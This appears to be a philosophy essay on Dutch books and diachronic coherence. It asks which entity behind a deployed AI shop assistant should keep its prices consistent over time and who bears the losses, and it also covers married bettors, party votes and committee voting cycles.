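# Which part of a deployed AI system should be consistent over time, and who pays when it is not

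## Consistency over time, sure losses and five candidate bearers

Diachronic coherence means that an agent's beliefs, prices or choices at different times fit together. An agent lacks this coherence if, for example, it buys something for $60 on Monday having already decided to sell it for $40 on Wednesday. Philosophers study such failures mostly through bets, because a bet turns a vague inconsistency into a sum of money that somebody loses.

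Firms now let language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it) quote prices, grant refunds and place orders. When such a system's prices conflict, someone may lose money, and it is not obvious what was inconsistent. The same product is a file of numbers, many separate conversations, a piece of software with a memory and tools, the current version in a series, and something one or two companies are responsible for. Here, the *bearer* is the entity whose attitudes at different times are supposed to fit together. The *payer*, which may be a different entity, is the party that loses assets when someone exploits a mismatch between those attitudes.

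Suppose an online shop that sells kettles uses another company's language model as the support assistant on its website. The assistant answers customers and, within a budget, pays refunds and buys products back.

### Prices as probabilities

A price can stand in for a probability. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if it rains tomorrow and nothing if it stays dry. An agent equally ready to buy or sell this ticket at $60 has a betting quotient for rain of 0.6, which is the price divided by the $100 at stake. This quotient measures the agent's degree of belief only if the agent cares about money alone and values every dollar equally. Real people don't meet these conditions. For example, someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might accept either of two $2 bets but refuse to take both together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* discusses the difficulties with this interpretation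 at length.

A Dutch book is a set of bets, each fair by the agent's own probabilities, that together lose the agent money whatever happens. If the agent prices the rain ticket at $60 and a matching ticket on dry weather also at $60, an opponent can sell it both for $120. Exactly one of them will pay $100, so the agent loses $20 either way, and the opponent doesn't need an opinion about the forecast. Bruno de Finetti proved in 1937 that prices avoid a Dutch book exactly when they obey the axioms of probability, which require, among other things, that the probabilities of rain and of no rain add up to 1.

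### A loss that needs two days

An agent can pass that test on Monday and again on Wednesday and still be open to exploitation, because the problem may lie in how it moves from one set of prices to the other. A Dutch strategy is a Dutch book in which the opponent offers bets at different times and chooses the later ones based on what has happened since. It is relevant to conditionalization, the usual rule for updating probabilities. Under this rule, an agent that learns E sets its new probability of H to its old probability of H given E, which is the old probability of H and E together divided by the old probability of E.

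The argument for the rule goes back to a course handout that the philosopher David Lewis wrote in 1972. In his 1997 introduction to *Why conditionalize?*, Lewis recalled that he had thought the argument was well known but could not find it in print, so he reconstructed it. Paul Teller published it in 1973 with Lewis's permission.

The following example, set a little artificially in the kettle shop, shows one failure of the rule. A batch of kettles is faulty. Let E be that the maker announces a recall on Tuesday, and H that the maker ends up paying compensation. On Monday the assistant prices E at 0.5 and H given E at 0.6, but it is built to price H at 0.4 once it learns of a recall. A customer who knows this sells it two tickets on Monday. The first costs $60 and pays $100 if H, but if there is no recall the customer takes it back and refunds the $60. The second costs $10 and pays $20 if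 there is a recall. Both prices are fair on Monday's probabilities, because the first ticket stays in force only if there is a recall, in which case it is worth 0.6 × $100 = $60, and the second is worth 0.5 × $20 = $10. If the recall comes, the customer returns on Wednesday and offers $40 for the first ticket. The assistant now prices H at 0.4, which makes $40 a fair price, so it sells.

| | No recall | Recall |
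|---|---|---|
| First ticket, bought on Monday | −$60, then +$60 refund | −$60 |
| Second ticket, bought on Monday | −$10 | −$10, then +$20 |
| Sale of the first ticket on Wednesday | none | +$40 |
| Total | −$10 | −$10 |

Whether the maker ever pays compensation does not affect the shop's loss, because by then the customer holds the ticket on it. The second ticket only evens out the loss between the two cases. Without it, the shop would lose $20 after a recall and nothing otherwise, so it could still lose but could not win. Skyrms (1993) gives the general formula in *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?*. The loss per dollar at stake is the gap between the old conditional probability and the new price, multiplied by the probability of E. In the shop that is 0.2 × 0.5 × $100, or $10. If the new price were too high instead of too low, the customer would take the other side of every bet.

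To plan a sure loss for the assistant, the customer must know in advance how it will revise its prices. Skyrms therefore applies the word "coherent" to today's prices together with the rule for updating them. Different prices on two days do not by themselves show incoherence. In an example from Gallow's *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import*, a perfectly rational agent gives a claim a probability of 0.6 and spends $0.60 on a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true. Evidence then lowers the probability to 0.4, and the agent spends another $0.60 on a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is false. It has now spent $1.20 on two tickets that will together pay exactly $1, so it is certain to lose $0.20. Yet the agent has done nothing wrong, and no opponent with the same information could have planned the loss, since the evidence might have pointed the other way. An opponent also cannot plan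 a sure loss for an agent that would pick its new prices at random.

The second condition is that the things the agent might learn must exclude one another and cover every case, as "recall" and "no recall" do. Gallow shows that if they overlap, an opponent can build a Dutch strategy even against agents who conditionalize. This matters for a support assistant, which might learn almost anything a customer types.

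Patrick Maher objected that the assistant could see the loss coming and refuse to trade on Monday. The shop's numbers illustrate Skyrms's reply. Suppose the assistant turns down both tickets. If the recall comes, the customer can still offer $40 on Wednesday for a new $100 ticket on H, and the assistant will sell one, because $40 is then its price. By Monday's numbers that ticket is worth $60, so the sale costs the assistant $20 on average, and there is a 0.5 chance that it takes place. Refusing on Monday therefore has an expected cost of $10, while accepting has a certain cost of $10, so by Monday's numbers the assistant saves nothing by refusing. Skyrms does not claim that the argument shows that an agent must have an updating rule at all, or that coherence is worth having no matter what an agent must give up for it.

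### Sure losses, bad bargains and mistakes

The assistant can lose the shop money for reasons unrelated to coherence. It might sell a kettle for $40 because the supplier's list contains a misprint and the true cost is $60. This is an ordinary mistake, and a customer would have to know something the assistant doesn't to set out to profit from it. The assistant might also grant a $30 credit to a customer who would have been happy with $10. This is a bad bargain because the shop got less than it could have, even though the assistant had its facts right and none of its prices conflict.

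A sure loss in the Dutch book sense differs from both because it follows from the agent's own evaluations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this internal defect from a loss that someone can inflict only by knowing more facts than the agent. A workable test is whether someone who knew only the assistant's prices and how it changes them, and nothing about kettles or the maker's plans, could have written down the whole series of trades beforehand.

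A "sure" loss is certain only if the trades take place, and a customer clever enough to exploit the prices may never turn up. A customer might also trade in the wrong direction. Alan Hájek pointed out that incoherent prices which guarantee the agent a loss also guarantee a gain if every bet is reversed. Many philosophers conclude that the monetary loss only illustrates a fault in the evaluations themselves. On that reading, a system can be incoherent for years without anyone losing money.

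It is harder to say whether every planned sure loss reveals a fault. The standard test case is a principle called Reflection, which holds that an agent's current probability for A, supposing the agent will later give A probability *r*, should be *r*. Bas van Fraassen showed in 1984 that an agent who violates Reflection is open to a Dutch strategy, built much like the one in the kettle shop. But sensible people violate it. William Talbott's example is a woman who is 99% sure she ate spaghetti last night, and did. She has spaghetti about one night in ten, so she expects that in a year, having forgotten the meal, she will give it a probability of 0.1. Reflection requires her to give it 0.1 today, on the supposition that she will give it 0.1 next year, which is absurd. Yet an opponent could sell her a ticket for $99 now that pays $100 if she ate the spaghetti, then buy it back for $10 in a year.

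Her problem is forgetting, which is not a failure of reason. Hitchcock's explanation, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that the opponent in such a case may need information that the agent lacks. A customer who has saved the transcript of a chat that the assistant can no longer see seems to be in the opponent's position. Philosophers have not agreed on how to tell which cases reveal irrationality. David Christensen doubts that bets spread over time reveal any general irrationality. Rachael Briggs proposed a test that keeps the argument for conditionalization and rejects the one for Reflection, and a reply, *Diachronic Dutch book arguments*, argues that the test sets the bar for coherence too high.

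### Five candidates

All of these arguments assume that whoever posts Monday's prices also posts Wednesday's. That is rarely in doubt for a person, but "the support assistant" could refer to at least five things, which differ in what persists, what they can remember and what they can own.

The first candidate is the weights, the trained numerical parameters that every conversation with the model shares. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) gives exact definitions of this and several other candidates in order to train models on them. The definitions are stipulated for an experiment, but they are useful. Under the paper's definition of the weights, the same set of parameter values is the same individual wherever it runs, changing the values makes a different individual, and the individual ends when no copy exists anywhere. The weights behind the kettle shop's assistant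 may be running for thousands of other businesses at the same time. They retain the effects of training but nothing from Monday's chat. They are somebody's property and own nothing.

An instance is one conversation or run of the model, with its own context and no access to others. It can hold to a price it quoted ten minutes ago because the quote is still in its context. It may be authorised to give $50 in refunds, but the money belongs to the shop. Where an instance ends is disputed. Hao and Ho say it ends with the running process, even if someone saves the text and replays it. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers holds that we talk to a virtual entity tied to a conversation's memory thread, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. On his view, if a chat began on Monday and resumed on another server on Wednesday, the customer would presumably be talking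 to the same entity. He also describes such entities as having "quasi-beliefs", but even these are not needed here, since someone can trade against any price the assistant will honour.

The third candidate is the model together with its scaffold, the software around it. *SIA* (2026), a paper on self-improving systems, defines the scaffold as all the fixed code in an agent: the system prompt (standing instructions placed before each exchange), the code that passes the model's requests to its tools, and the code that extracts an answer. In a shop, the scaffold also has to include stored memory. *Ada*, the agent in *Measuring What Persists* (2026), runs on a commercial model whose weights never change and which carries nothing over between sessions. All of Ada's continuity comes from software that inserts the same identity document, with eleven stated values, into every session and retrieves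 relevant records of earlier ones. A model with its scaffold can therefore remember on Wednesday what happened on Monday. It can also spend from an account through its tools, though the account is ordinarily in someone else's name.

However, an assistant can have a record and fail to use it. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) gives the example of an assistant that is meant to care about privacy. A stored privacy policy affects a decision only if the scaffold includes the policy, or a flag representing it, in the model's input at the time of the decision. Similarly, the kettle shop's memory could hold an accurate note that the ticket was bought for $60, and the assistant could still sell it for $40 because nothing retrieved the note.

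The next candidate is the lineage, the succession of model versions offered under one name or in one role. Hao and Ho define a close relative, the model family, as the series of checkpoints (saved states of a model), fine-tuned variants and successors. The family stays the same when any one member changes, and it ends only when no members remain. Their definition is based on descent, so if the shop moves the assistant to a rival supplier's model, the new model belongs to a different family, but customers still see the same assistant under the same name and in the same role. Information passes from one version in a lineage to the next only if someone trains the new version on old material or gives it the old files. A lineage has no money of its own either, although promises made in its name can outlast the version that made them.

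The last candidate is the developer-model composite, a model together with the organisation that trains, instructs, corrects and answers for it. It can remember through its staff and archives. It is also the only one of the five that can own things in the ordinary way, because it includes a company, which can hold a bank account, sign a contract and be sued. Whether the company also keeps attitudes of its own over time, as a group agent would, is a separate question.

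The kettle shop's assistant, though, involves two companies. The developer trained the weights and decides when a new version replaces the old. The shop, as the deployer, wrote the system prompt, connected the till and set the budget. When the assistant loses $10 on the recall tickets, the money comes out of the shop's account, and the developer still collects its fee. If a firm runs its own model on its own website, it fills both roles and the distinction doesn't matter. It matters when the roles are split, because the company best placed to change how the assistant revises its prices may have no financial stake in them.

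### Four questions for each case

The same four questions apply to any case of this kind, and the recall tickets show why they need separate answers. One question is whose attitudes conflict. Monday's conditional price of 0.6 conflicts with the price of 0.4 that the assistant will post after a recall. If the two prices come from separate conversations, neither instance contradicts itself, and the conflict belongs to something larger, such as the weights or the model with its scaffold.

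Who pays? The shop does, $10 a time, and a customer who has found the pattern can come back for more.

The developer or the shop could have prevented the loss, but an instance that opens on Wednesday with no record of Monday could not. The developer might have trained the model to revise its prices by conditionalization. The shop could have put the earlier purchase into the assistant's context, or forbidden it to resell anything for less than it paid. That ban is crude because it would also stop the assistant from selling at a loss when new evidence gives it good reason to lower its price.

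The case that those attitudes should fit together is strong when two conversations spend the same funds on the same ticket, but it weakens quickly as the conversations become less connected. On the same afternoon, the kettle shop might use a set of weights to answer customers while the kettle maker uses the same weights to negotiate with the shop over a discount. Neither company would want those two conversations to settle on one price for a kettle.

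## Two bettors who share a bank account

A bookie can make the same kind of certain profit from two people on one day as from one person on two days. In *Clever bookies and coherent beliefs*, Christensen (1991) imagines that he is out shopping with his wife, with whom he shares all his assets. He thinks the probability of rain today is 25%, and she thinks it is 50%. A bookie offers him a bet that wins him $1 if it stays dry and loses him $3 if it rains. At 25%, he expects to win three times for each loss, so the bet is fair and he takes it. The bookie then finds his wife and offers her a bet that wins her $2 if it rains and loses her $2 if it stays dry. At 50%, that bet is fair too, and she accepts.

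| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| His bet, on no rain | −$3 | +$1 |
| Her bet, on rain | +$2 | −$2 |
| Joint account | −$1 | −$1 |

The bookie makes $1 in any weather, and the joint account loses it. If the couple banked separately, the bookie would still make $1, but neither spouse would face a certain loss. The husband would gain $1 on a dry day, and the wife would gain $2 on a wet one. Their opinions about the weather are the same either way, so the sure loss comes from pooling the money.

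Christensen thinks it is obvious that neither spouse has been irrational. Two people can reasonably disagree about the weather, even if they share a bank account. But if the couple's sure loss doesn't show that either of them is irrational, it is unclear why a sure loss should show that one person who bets on Monday and again on Wednesday is irrational.

### A loss that one spouse can foresee

One answer is that the bookie may just be better informed than the people he bets with, since he knows both prices and each spouse knows only one. This answer does not work against another version Christensen discusses, which needs only one spouse's beliefs.

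Suppose the husband is unsure what his wife thinks. He gives a probability of 20% to her putting rain at 50%. Even on the supposition that she does, his own probability for rain stays at 25%. The bookie plans three bets:

1. The husband stakes $2 against $8 that his wife puts rain at 50%.
2. He stakes $30 against $10 that it will not rain, on the understanding that the bookie cancels the bet unless his wife puts rain at 50%.
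3. If she does put it at 50%, she stakes $20 against $20 that it will rain.

The first bet is fair at 20%, the second at a 75% probability of no rain, and the third at her 50%.

| | She does not put rain at 50% | She does, and it rains | She does, and it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | −$2 | +$8 | +$8 |
| Bet 2 | cancelled | −$30 | +$10 |
| Bet 3 | not offered | +$20 | −$20 |
| Joint account | −$2 | −$2 | −$2 |

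The loss follows the formula from the kettle shop. The gap between the husband's conditional probability and his wife's price is 0.25, the probability that the gap matters is 0.2, and $40 is at stake, so the loss is 0.25 × 0.2 × $40 = $2. The husband can calculate this before he places the first bet, because he needs to know only his own opinions and what it means for someone to put rain at 50%.

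Every figure in the table stays the same if the second bettor is the husband himself tomorrow instead of his wife, because the bookie's arithmetic doesn't depend on whether the two bettors are the same person. Today the husband gives a probability of 20% to waking up tomorrow with a probability of 50% for rain, and his probability for rain today, on the supposition that this happens, is still 25%. He makes the first two bets today and, if his opinion has changed in that way, the third tomorrow. This is the Dutch strategy against a person who violates Reflection, the principle of deferring to one's own later probabilities.

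So if the $2 loss proves that the husband must defer to his later self, it also proves that he must defer to his wife. His probability of rain, supposing that hers is 50%, would also have to be 50%. But nobody believes that spouses must defer to each other in this way.

Besides the forgotten spaghetti dinner, another reason to doubt Reflection is that it can contradict the probability axioms. Miller (2022), in *Nonrational Belief Paradoxes as Byzantine Failures*, recounts an example from Christensen. A woman thinks there is a small chance that she will later be 95% sure of the claim "none of my probabilities is above 90%". If she is, the claim must be false, because 95% is above 90%. The axioms therefore require her probability for the claim, conditional on her later being 95% sure of it, to be 0, but Reflection requires it to be 0.95.

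Mahtani gives a more ordinary example in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*. Delia is 70% confident that kebabs are healthy. She thinks there is a 20% chance that by ten o'clock she will be drunk and, for no good reason, 90% confident that they are healthy. Supposing that this will happen doesn't change her present confidence that kebabs are healthy, which seems sensible. Yet three bets that follow the same pattern as the husband's would cost her 4p for every £1 at stake.

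### Inconsistent, but whose inconsistency?

Christensen concludes that a betting loss reveals an inconsistency in a set of beliefs but cannot show that the set ought to be consistent. The husband's and wife's beliefs, taken together, are inconsistent because no single assignment of probabilities gives rain both 25% and 50%. Their lost dollar illustrates the inconsistency but doesn't establish that their beliefs should be treated as one set. Hardly anyone doubts that one person's beliefs at a single moment belong together, so the ordinary Dutch book argument still applies to them. The claim that a person's beliefs at two different moments belong together needs a separate argument.

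Christensen supports this with a prescient bookie, who knows in advance how a person will change her mind. In Mahtani's example, a cricket follower thinks in the morning that the probability of the match being cancelled is one half. By lunchtime storm clouds have gathered, and she raises it to three quarters. A bookie who foresaw the change could buy from her in the morning, for 50p, a promise of £1 if the match is cancelled, and sell it back to her at lunchtime for 75p. She would lose 25p whether or not the match was cancelled. Only people who never change their minds are safe from this bookie. Christensen calls this rule Calcification, and it is absurd, since anyone who followed it could learn nothing from the clouds. So being open to a planned sure loss is not enough by itself to make someone irrational.

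Skyrms thinks this kind of scepticism, including Christensen's, comes from judging a pair of belief states on two days instead of the updating strategy that connects them. The cricket follower may have an excellent strategy. If she updates by conditionalization, a bettor can't secure any payoff against her over two days that he couldn't have secured by betting on the first day alone. So as long as her first-day prices obey the probability axioms, he has no guaranteed profit. The prescient bookie wins because he knows which observation is coming.

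That is a good answer to Calcification. It works less well against the married couple, because the bookie who plans the three bets needs no foresight. The couple's dealings can even be written as a strategy of the kind Skyrms describes. The husband supplies today's prices, and the rule for later prices is that the couple will trade rain at 50% if the wife turns out to put it at 50%. This strategy is incoherent by Skyrms's standard, but nobody holds it as their own strategy. In Skyrms's model, a single bookmaker posts today's prices, adopts the rule and honours both. Skyrms then treats adopting the rule as the first move in a game and shows that whoever makes that move does best to choose conditionalization, but neither spouse ever made such a move for them both.

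Mahtani instead tightens the meaning of a guaranteed loss, using logical consistency as her model. A set of sentences is inconsistent if no interpretation of their non-logical words makes them all true. Someone who believes that all pencils are fish is deluded but consistent, because "pencils" could have meant cats and "fish" could have meant mammals. Mahtani proposes that a set of bets reveals incoherence only if it loses money under every interpretation. She pictures a bookie with a spreadsheet of someone's probabilities who can read the logical form of each sentence but doesn't know what the non-logical words mean. If the person gives 0.6 to "all whales are mammals" and 0.5 to its denial, the bookie can sell them a £1 ticket on each for a total of £1.10 and be sure of making 10p, whatever "whales" and "mammals" mean.

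This bookie can't be sure of making a profit from Delia, because two of the three bets concern her own later probability. If "probability" in those bets meant something other than the price at which she trades, "at ten o'clock Delia's probability is 0.9" could be false even though she trades at 0.9 at that time. The bookie would then have to cancel the second bet while the third went ahead, and Delia could finish 6p up. The Dutch strategy for Reflection therefore fails.

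Mahtani's test gives different results for Christensen's two versions of the couple's bets. The three-bet version fails for the same reason as the bets against Delia, since it includes bets about what the wife thinks. The original two-bet version passes because one spouse bets on rain, the other bets against it, and the account loses $1 whatever "rain" means, provided that they both mean the same thing by it. So the test gives a principled reason not to defer to a spouse or to a later self, but it does not rule out Christensen's first case. The test determines whether a list of probabilities is coherent, but someone must first decide whose probabilities go on the list.

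Mahtani does not reach a verdict on conditionalization. The strategy against people who violate it passes her test only if the bookie may know beforehand how they would respond to each piece of evidence, including evidence that arrives after they have forgotten something. She considers a weaker rule that covers only people who have kept all their earlier evidence. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) is more definite. It claims that the argument for Reflection depends on dubious assumptions of infallibility, and that without them, someone who violates Reflection but conditionalizes faces no sure loss, while someone who updates by any other rule still does.

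### Treating one's past self as another person

We can also take Christensen's comparison further than he did. In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden argues that two moments in one person's life stand in no special rational relation to each other. He begins with an apparent counterexample, a physicist called Fickle Frank who favours four different interpretations of quantum mechanics in one day without getting any new evidence. Frank seems irrational, but physicists at a conference who hold similarly conflicting views do not. Hedden's explanation is that the physicists have different evidence, whereas Frank has the same evidence all day. If the physicists shared all their evidence, they too would have to agree.

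On his view, what a person ought to believe at a time does not depend directly on what she believes at other times, and her opinions about her beliefs at other times should play the same role in her thinking as her opinions about other people's beliefs. Past beliefs can still matter, but only through the traces they leave in the present mind, such as memories. Sarah Moss's *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy* belongs to the same school.

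In one argument, Hedden imagines a machine that scans a woman in New York, destroys her body and at the same moment builds two exact duplicates, one in Los Angeles and one in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either duplicate is the original woman. Suppose the Los Angeles duplicate then learns something new. Hedden says we need to know her evidence to work out what she should believe, but we don't need to settle whether she is the original woman. Conditionalization gets this wrong because it ties her new beliefs to the New York woman's old ones only if the two are the same person.

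Hedden compares the Dutch strategy to a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two prisoners each do what is best for themselves and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Few people conclude that rationality requires the prisoners to cooperate. Hedden admits that the two cases differ, but he doesn't think the difference matters. The prisoners don't care about each other, whereas Monday's bettor and Wednesday's bettor, like Christensen and his wife, want the same thing and disagree about how to get it.

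A critic could state the problem as three demands that nobody can meet together: the bettor ought to accept Monday's bets, ought to accept Wednesday's, and ought not to accept both sets. Hedden rejects the third. In his view, "ought" applies to a decision made at an instant, and nobody can decide on Monday what to do on Wednesday, because that requires a later self to cooperate.

He still has to explain why sensible people's beliefs are stable. He answers that any total body of evidence supports exactly one rational state of belief. Someone who is always in that state, and who only ever gains evidence, will look from outside like someone who conditionalizes. If she forgets something, her beliefs will shift, but she will have done nothing wrong. The premise that evidence supports only one rational state is controversial, and it changes the verdict on the shopping trip. If husband and wife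 have all the same evidence about the weather but disagree about the probability of rain, at least one of them has the wrong probability, just as if they were strangers.

In *A Reply to the Synchronist*, Abelard Podgorski argues that norms across time survive if they govern mental processes such as reasoning, which take time. In *Mental Processes and Synchronicity* (2016), Hedden finds Podgorski's cases unconvincing but allows that there may be such norms, as long as they derive from more basic requirements on what to believe at each moment.

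### Pasta for dinner

It seems odd for a couple to keep losing joint money to the same bookie and never mention it to each other, whatever one thinks of Hedden's metaphysics. Rowbottom made this objection to Christensen in 2013, adding that he talks to his own wife before investing a significant amount of their shared money. Easwaran and Stern, in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, largely agree with him. They also think that Christensen has refuted every universal rule of consistency over time, including conditionalization. On their account, a group of believers has reason to be coherent when its members share something they value and can coordinate to pursue it. The members can be different people or one person at different times.

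They show this by setting Christensen's story first in the car park and then inside the shop. In the car park, nothing the couple are about to do depends on the chance of rain, so they don't need to agree on it. Couples don't usually need to plan for a clever bookie waiting there. Inside, they are buying tonight's dinner. One expects sun and picks up strawberries and cheese for a picnic, while the other expects rain and buys a joint to roast by the fire. Each purchase is reasonable given the buyer's own forecast, but together they have paid for two dinners and will eat only one. If they had talked, they might have bought pasta, which is fine in any weather.

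A sure loss reveals a mistake only when the two bettors share an interest and can talk to each other. Easwaran and Stern imagine two congressmen of the same party, Paul and Mitch, who give probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3 to a rise in the stock market. Paul does something that will gain the party one point in the polls if the market rises and lose it two if the market falls. Mitch does something that will gain it one point if the market falls and lose it two if the market rises. The party loses a point either way, so the two men should have talked. If Mitch is replaced by Nancy, from the opposing party, the same loss to Paul's party reveals no mistake, since she may be delighted by it. If he is replaced by Sheldon, a donor who wants Paul's party to win but is legally barred from discussing strategy with him, the loss is unfortunate but not irrational.

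The conditions can also fail within a single life. After his conversion on the road to Damascus, Saul may regard his earlier self as a competitor. A person with a severe memory disorder may want the same things on Wednesday as on Monday but have no way to pass anything on. Easwaran and Stern don't consider the mismatch irrational in such a person. They are less sure about someone who forgets an evening because he drank too much. His later self could not have coordinated, but his earlier self could have stayed sober or left a note. The verdict depends on whether "able to coordinate" applies to each self separately or to the selves as a group.

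Their argument is about accuracy as well as money. The Brier score, a common way to score a forecast, squares its distance from the truth, so lower is better. If it rains, the husband's 25% and the wife's 50% have a combined score of 0.5625 + 0.25 = 0.8125. If it stays dry, they have 0.0625 + 0.25 = 0.3125. Had both said 37.5%, the totals would have been about 0.781 and 0.281, which is better in either case. But the same is true of any two strangers who disagree about the rain, so the score gives people a reason to agree only if they care about their combined accuracy. Easwaran and Stern accept this, and give the example of two rival fossil hunters who disagree about which end of a skeleton the head belongs on. A compromise would improve the rivals' combined score, but neither of them cares about it.

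### One account and two believers

The couple share the loss because they share an account, but their beliefs are still separate. The wife has never held a probability of 25% for rain, and the husband has never held 50%, so neither has changed their mind or contradicted themselves. Either could have prevented the loss by calling across the shop before taking the bet, and the reason to do so was practical, since the money was partly the other's.

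Acting on that reason needn't involve changing anyone's beliefs. The couple could agree that only one of them places bets, or that neither does without asking. Easwaran and Stern doubt that such plans are enough. People who share money can't foresee every choice they will face, so they need to agree on how large a possible gain must be, relative to the possible loss, to make a risk worth taking. Probabilities supply such ratios. This is a fair point about a long shopping trip, but less so about one bookie. Even where it holds, the agreed figure can be temporary. Easwaran and Stern say that a couple who adopted 50% for the trip would probably describe it as a supposition. They regard suppositions as short-lived beliefs, so for them an agreed figure for betting differs little from a shared opinion. But the husband can still use his own 25% to decide whether to carry an umbrella.

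A joint price also avoids a difficulty that Miller raises. When two friends add up a restaurant bill and get different totals, they may have no reliable way to discover who is wrong. There is no third person to break the tie, and splitting the difference works only if their errors happen to cancel out. The couple can protect themselves from the bookie without knowing the true chance of rain. If both trade at 37.5%, or at any other single figure they agree on, the bookie has no gap to exploit.

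The practical reason weakens as the shared stake shrinks or as talking takes more effort. Most couples would rather lose a dollar than argue about the weather for ten minutes, unless the bookie plans to come back every week. It also depends on when they can talk. If the bookie catches them in different aisles and neither has a phone, only a rule they agreed on before they left home can save the dollar.

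## A political party that votes in March, June and September

Unlike the couple in the shop, many groups have agreed rules, minutes, officers and a stated purpose, so it seems more natural to expect them to be consistent. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) argues that such groups must make their judgments fit together over time, and that those that do count as agents distinct from their members. Pettit's example is a political party.

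### Three consistent members and an inconsistent record

In March the party announces, after a majority vote, that it won't raise taxes if it wins office. In June it votes to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to spend more on other things as well. Pettit reduces the party to three members:

| | March: raise taxes? | June: more for defence? | September: more for other things? |
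|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | No, reduce it |
| B | No | No, reduce it | Yes |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | Yes | Yes |

Each member's plan balances. A would cut other spending to pay for defence, B would cut defence to pay for other spending, and C would raise taxes to spend more on both. The party's plan doesn't balance, because it promises more of both with no new taxes, and the example assumes that the party can't borrow the difference. No member changed their mind between March and September, and none of them holds the combination of views the party has adopted.

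The same thing can happen in a single afternoon. Legal scholars first noticed it in courts, as Kornhauser and Sager recount in *The Many as One*. Suppose a court must hold a defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge thinks both conditions hold. Another thinks there was a contract but no breach, and the third thinks there was a breach but no valid contract. A majority finds that each condition holds, but a majority also finds the defendant not liable. Kornhauser and Sager named this the doctrinal paradox.

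Pettit calls the general problem the discursive dilemma, since it can arise in any group that reasons together, with or without legal doctrine. It is harder to escape when the votes are spread over time, because each vote adds to the positions the party has taken, and eventually a question comes up whose answer follows from those positions. This can happen even if members supported the March pledge for entirely different reasons, and so had no agreed reasons for that vote to contradict.

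### Which vote should give way

In September the party can follow either its members' new votes or the decisions it made in March and June. Following the new votes respects the members' current views but makes the party's programme inconsistent. Following the earlier decisions keeps the programme consistent, but the party has to reject spending that two of its three members want. This second method, in which earlier judgments determine later ones, is the premise-based procedure.

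The premise-based procedure can commit a group to something every member opposes. In another of Pettit's examples, three workers who own their company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is worth making only if the danger is serious, the protection works and they can bear the loss of pay. Each worker doubts a different one of these claims, so each claim passes by two votes to one, even though every worker would vote against the sacrifice. The chair can then announce that the group intends to give up the pay rise, although no member intends to.

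The party could also reverse an earlier vote, for example by dropping the tax pledge. Pettit allows this occasionally but not as a general practice, because nobody could take seriously a party that always rewrote its past commitments to suit its latest vote. He expects groups to let past judgments decide "usually, though not inevitably". In later work, he and Christian List said they had never meant the premise-based procedure to be the default.

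This caution is justified because the result depends on the order in which the party votes on the issues. If it settles taxes and defence first, it must adopt A's programme to stay consistent with its record. If it settles taxes and other spending first, its record rules out more money for defence, and it ends up with B's programme. If it settles defence and other spending first, it must raise taxes, as C wants. The procedure guarantees a consistent programme, but whoever sets the agenda can choose which of the three it is without changing anyone's vote.

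### Why the party should be consistent at all

Pettit argues that people pursuing a purpose together need shared judgments about their opportunities and about which means will work. Unless the task is as simple as a tug-of-war, they have to discuss these judgments, so the group builds up a history of known positions. Eventually, a new question will have only one answer consistent with those positions, and the members might not vote for it.

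If the group accepts the inconsistency, its actions can't all advance the same purpose, and it can't credibly claim that they do. It then loses influence over its members and the respect of outsiders. Pettit concludes that a group with a purpose has to check its judgments as a group for consistency, because checking each member's judgments separately isn't enough.

The inconsistent party loses effectiveness and credibility, or in Pettit's words becomes a "laughing-stock". This is not a betting argument, because it involves no opponent and no guaranteed loss of money. A bookie would also have trouble finding prices to trade against, because on Pettit's account groups like this record only on-or-off judgments, not degrees of belief.

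Pettit's demand for consistency is looser than the one a Dutch strategy argument supports. A bookie can exploit a single gap between prices, whereas a party can survive an occasional contradiction, and Pettit accepts that it may sometimes choose to live with one. But his argument also gives a reason for treating a particular set of judgments as one set, which Christensen found missing from the betting arguments. The party's votes belong together because they guide actions that serve a common purpose and because the party presents them to the public as a single programme.

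Pettit contrasts the party with the public. An opinion poll may find that people want lower taxes, more defence spending and more spending on everything else. This is no reason to criticise the public, because each person polled may have a consistent view and the public never promised to make its answers fit together.

The claim about effectiveness is stronger than the claim about credibility. Once in office, the party has one budget, and no finance minister can carry out all three votes. The claim about credibility is partly empirical, and Pettit supports it only with examples. There is also evidence against it, since voters do sometimes elect parties whose budget promises are inconsistent.

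### A committee that pays to end up where it started

Inconsistent group choices can also cost money directly. Suppose the party has a three-person committee that books its annual conference, and the members rank the possible venues differently:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Coast | Lake | Hills |
| Ben | Lake | Hills | Coast |
| Cath | Hills | Coast | Lake |

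The committee has booked a venue on the coast. A travel agent offers to change the booking for $1, paid from the committee's common fund, and returns with a new offer after each change. Every member cares more about the venue than about their share of the fee, a third of a dollar, so they vote according to their rankings of the venues.

| Offer | In favour | Against | Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast to hills | Ben, Cath | Ann | −$1 |
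| Hills to lake | Ann, Ben | Cath | −$2 |
| Lake to coast | Ann, Cath | Ben | −$3 |

The committee is back at the coast with $3 less. Each member's own ranking is orderly, but a majority prefers the hills to the coast, the lake to the hills and the coast to the lake. The committee had these circular preferences before the first offer and never revises them, whereas the kettle shop's assistant lost money because of how it revised its prices. The agent needs time only to collect the money. The $3 comes out of the common fund, so each member is a dollar worse off, even though each voted against one of the changes.

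To prevent this, the committee needs both accurate minutes and a rule for acting on them, such as never paying to return to a venue it has paid to leave. That rule would block the last change and leave the conference at the lake with the fund down $2. The committee would do better to choose among all three venues before paying for anything. Majority voting can't settle that choice, so the members would have to let the chair decide, or draw lots, and then keep to the result.

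### What the members need to know

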